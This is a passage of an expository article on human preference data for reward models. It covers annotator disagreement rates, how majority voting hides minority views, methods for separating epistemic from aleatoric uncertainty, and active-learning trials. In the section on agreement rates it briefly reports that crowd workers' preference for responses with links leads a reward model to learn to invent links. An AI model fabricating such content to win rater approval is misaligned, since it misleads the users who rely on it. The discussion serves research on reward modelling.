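Real figures exist for both of the last two columns. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the labellers had only been guessing, taking a majority would not have raised agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 pairs after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same response 68% of the time, so fixed tastes can't be the whole explanation either. The sample was small and the task was different, but if people contradict themselves that often, two people with identical tastes would disagree about as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's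 annotators did.

Newer datasets include several labels for each pair. In MultiPref, the source of the necklace pair, four annotators labelled each of about 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of these, meaning they favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 24%. Zhang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

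*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's next dataset, but the team calculated it after cleaning the data. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest together and dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2. If five annotators gave −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the rule would keep 2, 2 and 3 and record a clear win for the second response, although two of the five preferred the first.

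How close a pair looks also depends on who labels it. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI compared responses to general, scientific and coding prompts, and their scores cluster around −2 and 2. Annotators from another firm, Translated, compared responses in languages other than English, and their scores cluster around 0. HelpSteer3 suggests that the firms may train people to be more or less decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, a developer who discarded weak preferences would lose a much larger share of the multilingual data than of the rest.

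Two crowd workers and two experts annotated each pair in MultiPref. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, on a scale that allows ties. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

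Chance could produce a figure similar to this 9.2% even if expertise made no difference to what annotators prefer. If all four annotators came from just one of the imaginary populations above, the two halves would pick opposite winners on about 7% of such pairs if that population made random errors or was split into two camps, and on about 12% if it guessed. Comparing groups formed at random would show how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

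### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each of their two datasets and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
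|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One of the underspecified prompts asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other imitates the command line. Both readings are reasonable, and a clearer prompt would probably have prevented the disagreement.

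Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by annotators. Their evidence is weaker than the shares make it seem, because they inferred the causes from the text. If one response is long and the other short, the disagreement can always be attributed to length, even when an annotator clicked the wrong button. The categories also don't include carelessness by annotators. The errors in the table are errors in the responses, which annotators may overlook or forgive.

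The strength of annotators' preferences is better evidence that they really disagree. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

If people's tastes differed a lot, a reward model trained on one group's labels would predict another group's poorly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, compared with 72.4% on the training groups. This small drop suggests that the groups had similar tastes on the whole. But it may understate how much individuals differ, because one company hired and instructed all the labellers, and individual differences partly average out within a group.

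### Carelessness, unclear criteria and missing preferences

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model how carelessness affects the answers. If a share $p$ of all people would pick the first response, a particular user picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. When $p$ is 80%, a user with $\eta = 0.5$ picks the first response only 65% of the time, so carelessness makes clear pairs look close. To estimate attentiveness, Cai and Li pair a stronger model with a weaker one and count how often each user chooses the stronger model. An attentive user who actually prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and a filter based on this estimate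 would remove both kinds of user.

Annotators may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Asking about each separately lets the developer decide how to weigh them.

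*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some answers don't record a preference. It draws on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer political questions without having an opinion and give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. Similarly, in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, one annotator saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

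Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave an identical response scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view.

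These proportions come from cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The cases are also ratings of single responses, and a rater who becomes stricter may lower every score without changing which responses they prefer.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that filtering for consistency favours strict raters, because someone who gives nearly everything the maximum rating has little room to be inconsistent.

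### The human cost of close questions

People appear to be less reliable on close comparisons, although the direct evidence is limited. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice on 17 of the 29 pairs (59%) where they had first called one response slightly better, and on 34 of the other 46 (74%). The 59% rate is barely above chance, but with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 41% to 74%.

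Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers, who agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model and about 80% when a person had written one of them. After discussing comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion wouldn't normally remove a difference in taste, so unless some researchers gave way, much of the disagreement probably arose because one person had noticed something that another had missed.

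Hesitation may help to identify pairs that annotators disagree on. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, found that those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while those who re-read the text were more likely to agree.

Jha's results seem to count against the idea that annotators disagree more when responses are close in quality. Experts and crowd workers disagreed on 48% of pairs when the two models behind the responses were close in quality, and on 51% when they were far apart. But a model's overall quality is a poor guide to the quality of any one response, because a weak model can answer an easy question well.

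In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues studied what happens when an algorithm seeks out close comparisons. The robots in the study learned what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. Suppose the person's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. An algorithm trying to halve that range with one question would ask the person to choose between, say, 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular acquisition function (a rule for scoring questions), gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

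They propose choosing the question with the greatest information gain instead:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits and $\omega$ is a possible set of preferences. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how uncertain the person would be. For the running pair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the Sami pair, with half the plausible models at 0.95 and half at 0.05, the terms are 1 bit and about 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

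Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the simulated tasks, preferred the resulting behaviour. The study did not measure how often people answered close questions wrongly. Its error rates come from simulated users, which follow an assumed choice rule that makes them err more on close questions. The results are mainly evidence against using near-duplicates, and they don't show that people struggle with a trade-off like the necklace pair.

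### How averaging hides minorities

A standard reward model's input includes the prompt and the response but no information about who is judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. In its main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. The wealthy students slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very important to poorer students.

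Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions a grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, and each label counts equally however much is at stake for the person, so the reward model learns a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ against mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. For example, there might be three answers to the necklace question, which 60% of annotators rank long, medium, short from best to worst, and the other 40% rank medium, short, long. The long answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the medium one 70% and the short one 20%. The reward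 model therefore puts the medium answer first, although 60% of annotators prefer the long one to it. Without the short answer, the long one would have come first. Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the short answer to the medium one, the long answer would win.

If a developer drops the pairs on which people disagree, only the comparison between the medium and short answers remains. A model could learn from that comparison that longer is better and then rank the long answer first, although 40% of people like it least.

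More generally, discarding disagreement makes a model more confident in the majority's view. Suppose 20% of people hold a minority view on some type of pair, and five randomly chosen annotators label each pair of that type:

| Rule for recording labels | Share of recorded labels that follow the minority | Margin the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 20% | 1.4 |
| Record the majority of the five | 6% | 2.8 |
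| Keep only unanimous pairs | 0.1% | 6.9 |

All three rules favour the majority, but the last leaves almost no sign that anyone disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real reward models. Annotators judged which response was more helpful in half of Anthropic's dataset and which was more harmful in the other half. The hidden context is which question they were answering, because the reward model's input doesn't include it. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, while one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. The team proposes reward models that predict a spread of scores, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does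 too.

### What agreement rates leave out

A model trained on many labels can be more reliable than the people who supplied them. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it was trained on the crowd workers' labels. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but shared errors do not. Bai and colleagues note that crowd workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. If most workers make that mistake, agreement is high and the model learns to invent links.

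Most studies of annotators don't go on to train a model on the labels. Jha found that experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in MultiPref identically even though they disagreed about individual pairs. Jha conjectures that reward models would be more sensitive to these disagreements because they learn from individual labels, but does not train one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did test filtering. Low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than confident ones, but removing the low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Removing the workers who agreed least with others did not help either.

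## Whether reward models can tell ignorance from real disagreement

A developer paying for labels would want to buy them for the Sami pair and not the running pair. The predicted probability may not distinguish the two, so the developer also needs an estimate of how much of the uncertainty comes from missing data. Several methods produce such an estimate, but its accuracy is much less well established.

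### Dividing the uncertainty into bits

The information gain that Bıyık and colleagues used to choose questions for robots is also the basis of an older acquisition function. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced it as BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It divides the entropy of a label into two parts, much as the earlier formula divided the variance:

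$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid X]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid X)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[Y \mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is that information gain, also called mutual information, with the members of an ensemble as the possible sets of preferences. Here are two pairs with the same average, as predicted by ten reward models:

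| Predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic (BALD score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five give 0.9 and five give 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

We can check the 0.53 by calculating how much the label reduces our uncertainty about which group of models is right. Before the label arrives, the two groups are equally plausible, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the annotator picks the first response, the models that gave it 0.9 become nine times as plausible as the others. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.53. A second label on the same pair would add only about 0.21 bits of information. *BALD and BED* (2022) explains that the two calculations always agree, and that the earlier one is more convenient because it doesn't require working out how each possible label would change the model.

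The 2011 paper tested BALD on small datasets with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. BALD reached a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection in both preference and classification tasks.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will face, so it can favour labels that are very informative about irrelevant cases. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD, the version for choosing many examples at once, can mix up the two kinds of uncertainty. The most serious problem for reward models is that the BALD score depends entirely on which models count as plausible. If all ten members rate the longer translation in the Sami pair higher because they all learned to reward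 length, the score is close to zero.

### How the estimators work

The most common method is an ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built each member by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with a random one and fine-tuning the whole network on comparisons. For each member, they also gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random, so each member learned from a different half of the data. They estimated epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

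Training many copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so in most later methods the ensemble members share more of the model. Some methods train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each member. Others freeze the language model and train only several small reward heads. The heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on a base model of about two billion. Dropout uses only one trained model, switches off random parts of it, and records how much the output changes.

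A Bayesian last layer needs only one head. It treats the final weights $w$ as uncertain and calculates which values the data leave plausible. Write $d_i$ for the feature difference of labelled pair $i$, as before, and $p_i$ for its predicted probability. The uncertainty about a response with features $\phi$ is

$$u = \sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi}, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

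The sum is the Fisher information from the labelled pairs, and $\lambda$ expresses how strongly the developer assumes in advance that the weights are small. The uncertainty is therefore large in directions that the labelled pairs don't cover. If the developer drops the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, as some methods do, the estimate depends on which pairs annotators have labelled but not on which responses they chose, so disagreement between annotators can't inflate it. But like other estimates based on Fisher information, it can still miss the model's ignorance of Northern Sami if the features are uninformative.

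These methods all aim at epistemic uncertainty. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a reward head, URM, that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. Their training data are ratings of single responses for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. For a rating $R$, the loss is, up to a constant,

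$$\log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

The best $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and the predicted mean. That distance is large when raters disagree, but also when the model predicts the mean badly, so $s^2$ includes some of the model's ignorance, which it is supposed to exclude.

The loss determines whether $s$ is meaningful. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared error. On average that error is $(\mu-R)^2 + s^2$, so training pushes $s$ towards zero however much people disagree. Yet this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, while the version with a meaningful $s$ scored 91.7. A high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are good.

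To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and took the largest gap between their rewards. They tested this estimate and the variance from a single URM on random multiplication problems, which served as unfamiliar data. As intended, the three models' rewards differed more on these problems than on familiar conversations. But the variance from a single URM also rose. One test item correctly states that 233 × 6124 = 1,426,892, and careful raters would have little reason to disagree about that, so the variance apparently reflected unfamiliarity too. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to distinguish, and they filter out responses with a high value of either. That is a reasonable way to avoid unreliable rewards, but a developer choosing what to label needs to know which kind of uncertainty is high.

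Quantile regression also estimates the spread of ratings, but it learns several percentiles instead of assuming a bell curve. For the 90th percentile, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one too high by the same amount. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a reward model of this kind by Dorka (2024) can represent distributions with several peaks. Such a model would suit a response that half of raters score at 2 and half at 8. A bell curve would centre on 5 even though no rater gave that score.

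| Method | Where the estimate comes from | Intended to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Differences between members' predictions | Epistemic | Members can share a mistake |
| Dropout | Changes when parts of one model are switched off | Epistemic | Every prediction comes from the same trained weights |
| Bayesian last layer | Directions that labelled pairs don't cover | Epistemic | It takes the features as given |
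| Mean and variance head | Spread of labels around the predicted mean | Aleatoric | The model's own errors add to the spread |
| Quantile regression | Predicted percentiles of the labels | Aleatoric | The model's own errors add to the spread |

### What one label per pair leaves open

A model can be well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as it predicts, and still have more to learn. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a model that predicts heads with a probability of 50% because it can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. This model is as well calibrated as one that predicts 50% for a fair coin.

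Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between 1,000 pairs and predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first response in each. Annotators might be evenly split on every pair, or 90% might prefer the first response on half of the pairs and 90% the second on the other half. With one label per pair, about 500 labels favour the first response in either case. Two labels per pair distinguish the cases, because two annotators agree 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. They also let us estimate the epistemic part of the model's uncertainty. In the second case, both annotators pick the first response on 41% of pairs, and $0.41 - 0.5^2 = 0.16$, which is the variance of probabilities that are 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half.

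Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. The model learns to predict both labels for an input and is given the first before it predicts the second. The first label doesn't help if the model already has the right probability, and it helps more when the model had more left to learn. Johnson and colleagues prove that this correctly measures the model's error, provided that its predictions for pairs of labels are well calibrated. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also conclude that this approach needs more than one label per input. For preferences, the labels should come from different people. One person with a firm taste would give the same answer twice on the necklace pair, which would make it look as if everybody agreed.

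Ensembles and Bayesian methods can work with one label per pair because they rely on assumptions, for instance that pairs with similar features have similar preference rates. If the assumptions are wrong, more data may not help. Johnson and colleagues give a simple example where an ensemble trained on a large sample can't fit a region in which the true probability changes quickly. Its members converge on the same wrong answer there, so the estimated uncertainty is low.

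Even a thousand labels on each pair wouldn't distinguish the running pair from the necklace pair, since both would come out at 50–50. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a reward model that is meant to capture the difference. It gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for how much people's opinions of it vary. The probability of preferring the first response is

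$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are. Fang and colleagues also prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the scale of the variance, however many people label each pair.

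Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no judgements about each response on its own, which they call anchors. One asks whether the response exceeds a low standard $\tau_1$, and the other whether it exceeds a higher one $\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people say yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the two standards score 0 and 2. If 84% of people put a response above the lower standard and 16% put it above the higher, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The running responses might look like the first case and the necklace responses like the second.

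In a simulation with known means and variances, the model recovered both with anchors. Without anchors, the variance seems to add little on real data. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, scored 79.4% on RewardBench as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and 78.7% with a variance output but no anchors. The best version with anchors reached 83.8%.

That improvement is limited evidence about disagreement because the anchor judgements didn't come from people. Fang and colleagues produced them by applying two cut-offs to scores from another reward model or a language model judge. Each response has one fixed score, so the anchors contain no disagreement between people, and the spread that the model learns from them may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict. The ordinary reward model also didn't receive the extra scores, which could have improved its accuracy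 too.

Labels that directly record disagreement seem to help models estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which is not about preferences, reports a correlation of 0.785 for its aleatoric estimate when trained with such labels and 0.523 without them. The correlation for its epistemic estimate was about 0.28 in both cases.

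### The 2022 experiments with ensembles

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons that a reward model needs. They knew of no earlier work that had fine-tuned a language model while actively choosing which data points people should label. They used a model with 417 million parameters and the 92,858 training comparisons of Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At each step, an algorithm chose one of 16 random comparisons and revealed its label, until it had 4,096 labels.

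They compared four ways of choosing:

- **Random** picked any comparison.
- **Uncertainty** picked the one with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- **Variance** picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most.
- **Thompson sampling** picked a member at random and chose the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.

None of the other three did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same after 1,024 labels, and on news summaries that the model hadn't trained on.

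Gleave and Irving suggest that the uncertainty rule favoured comparisons on which people's answers were close to random. Aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. But the variance rule, which was supposed to avoid this problem, also failed. They considered three explanations: the uncertainty estimates might be poor, the rule for turning them into choices might be poor, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative.

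To check the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability for each comparison, which human labels don't provide. They therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated it as an oracle, then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from its probabilities. They measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's on each comparison, and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more where this error was larger.

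The ensemble's members disagreed more where its error was larger, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if both ranked the comparisons identically, was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. The highest value corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better, and training the members on different halves of the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, which shows that a model can give accurate probabilities overall without reliably indicating where it is wrong.

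Gleave and Irving think the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Earlier work had more success with ensembles trained from scratch. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that a similar method saved labels in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving suspect a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained model makes fine-tuning efficient but also keeps the members from differing. They propose pretraining several models separately but didn't try it, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

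The experiment also left little room to improve on random selection. Even a model of this size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the labellers only 61.8% of the time, so a perfect choice of 4,096 comparisons might not have looked much better than a random one. Gleave and Irving add that summarisation is a narrow task where random selection may be unusually strong. The oracle test is more informative than the active-learning result because it measures the estimates directly. Later trials of active learning used larger models and other selection rules, with mixed results.

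### Comparisons from 2026

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of 8 adapters, dropout on a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian last layer. The base models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some are general language models, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap.

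Its main score gives credit for confident correct predictions and deducts for confident wrong ones. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $c$ and $w$ are the shares of all pairs with confident correct and confident wrong predictions, the score is

$$\frac{c}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{w}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

A model with 80% accuracy that is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones has $c = 0.40$ and $w = 0.04$, which gives a score of about 0.37.

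The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the method. The two methods that freeze the base model did worse than the two that fine-tune it when the base was a general language model, but they improved a lot when the base had already gone through reward training. Scores levelled off as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

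The success of methods that share a frozen base does not necessarily contradict Gleave and Irving. The *RewardUQ* score rises with accuracy, so a better base can raise it even if the uncertainty estimates track the model's errors no better than before. The comparison also does not include any version of the oracle test.

Calibration was fairly good in *RewardUQ*, with predicted probabilities off by less than 0.1 on average for the two sizes of general model it examines most closely. This is weak evidence that the models can tell ignorance from real disagreement. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, so a model that predicted 50% for everything would have a calibration error of zero.

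*RewardUQ* also makes it harder to tell ignorance from real disagreement when responses are near-duplicates, because it builds its ranges by combining the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other. Suppose the two running responses have the same features and the same reward, give or take 1. Any error in one reward would also be in the other, so the margin is certainly zero. But the method would put the margin anywhere between −2 and 2, and the probability that one response is preferred between 12% and 88%. A developer who relied on that range would send the pair to annotators as if the model lacked data.

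*RewardUQ* acknowledges that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on an assumption. It treats the reward as fixed and attributes all aleatoric uncertainty to the random choice in the Bradley-Terry model. URM instead lets the reward vary, so a 60–40 split could come from a small reward margin with little variation or a larger margin with more variation. Two correct calculations can therefore divide the same uncertainty differently.

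After training a reward model, developers often lower the reward of responses about which the model is uncertain, as a precaution. Hahami and colleagues derive how large this deduction should be. If the reward follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the lowered reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They test no reward models, and they stress that the deduction is useful only if $\sigma^2$ tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

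Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of variance. The typical relative error in a variance estimated from $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This is 100% for three members, the size of URME's ensemble, 71% for five, and still 22% for the 42 members in Gleave and Irving's largest ensemble. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. Any similarity between the members is a further source of error, which adding more members doesn't fix.

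Hahami and colleagues also blame the Bradley-Terry loss for poor calibration, because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. The criticism is fair for majority votes, which exaggerate preferences, but not for labels from single, randomly chosen annotators. Fang and colleagues' results fit this. On a benchmark of human preferences, a reward model trained on the majority votes in MultiPref had a Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, of 0.295, while one trained on the actual vote shares scored 0.236.

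### What a valid test would look like

Many papers test an uncertainty estimate by discarding the most uncertain predictions and checking whether accuracy rises on the rest. Accuracy rose when Lou and colleagues did this, but it would rise whichever kind of uncertainty the estimate picked up, because models do badly both on pairs their training data covers poorly and on pairs that people disagree about.

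A proper test would vary the two things separately. It would need pairs with labels from several people, some on topics that the reward model had trained on and some on topics that the developer had deliberately left out. After recording the estimates, the developer would add training data on the missing topics and measure again. If the separation works, the results should look like this:

| Pairs | Epistemic estimate before | Epistemic estimate after | Aleatoric estimate after |
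|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic, people agree | Low | Low | Low |
| Familiar topic, people split | Low | Low | High |
| Missing topic, people agree | High | Low | Low |
| Missing topic, people split | High | Low | High |

The table has no column for the aleatoric estimate before the new data arrive, because a model cannot predict whether people would agree about a topic without data on it.

The test should also compare pairs with the same predicted probability. Otherwise, an estimate could pass just by being high whenever the prediction is close to 50%. Among pairs predicted near 50%, the epistemic estimate should be higher for those with a clear human majority, like the Sami pair, than for those with an even split, like the necklace pair.

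Each of the studies above tests only part of whether reward models can tell ignorance from real disagreement. Gleave and Irving used known probabilities, but these came from a model, and the test didn't compare pairs with the same predicted probability. Lou and colleagues compared unfamiliar arithmetic with familiar examples that had consistent scores, so they didn't test familiar examples that people disagree about. Fang and colleagues' simulation checks the variance between people but not the model's ignorance. RewardBench records one correct answer for each pair, so *RewardUQ* couldn't compare its results with human disagreement.

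MultiPref already contains suitable data, with four annotators for each pair of responses. If 90% of people prefer one response, all four annotators will agree about 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% if people were evenly split. Four labels are too few to classify a single pair reliably, but the difference would be obvious over a few hundred pairs.

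## Trials of choosing which pairs to have labelled

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that active learning did no better than labelling pairs at random. Since then, some trials have reported needing between a third and nine tenths fewer labels, while others have again found no benefit. The trials use acquisition functions that select quite different pairs, and hardly any simply select the closest comparisons.

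### The loop and the baseline

In each round of most trials, the developer has a language model write several responses to each prompt, scores the possible pairs with an acquisition function, sends the top-scoring pairs to annotators, and retrains on all the labels so far. The developer then uses the retrained model to score the next round's candidates. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 possible pairs and 100 make 4,950, so the developer has many to choose from even when buying only one label per prompt.

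Trials should compare active learning with random selection from the same candidates, using the same number of labels and the same training. Random selection takes no extra work, and it is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it covers each kind of prompt in proportion to how common it is and doesn't tend to collect near-duplicates or nonsense. If the active learner also gets fresher responses or more frequent retraining than the baseline, the trial measures the effect of those as well.

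Some trials report a higher win rate with the same number of labels, and others report fewer labels for the same win rate. The second measure can make a small difference look large. For example, if random selection gives a 59% win rate with 10,000 labels and 60% with 20,000, an algorithm that reaches 60% with 10,000 labels halves the number needed but raises the win rate by only one percentage point.

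### Pairs that an ensemble disagrees about

In a 2017 trial, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models to predict which of two short clips of a simulated robot or Atari game a person would prefer. They requested labels for the pairs on which the predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

For language models, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways of picking two responses out of 100 that Gemini Nano, a small Google model, had written for each prompt:

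- Passive exploration takes two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of ten small reward heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and takes its favourite response, then draws another member and takes that one's favourite, repeating the draw if the two coincide.

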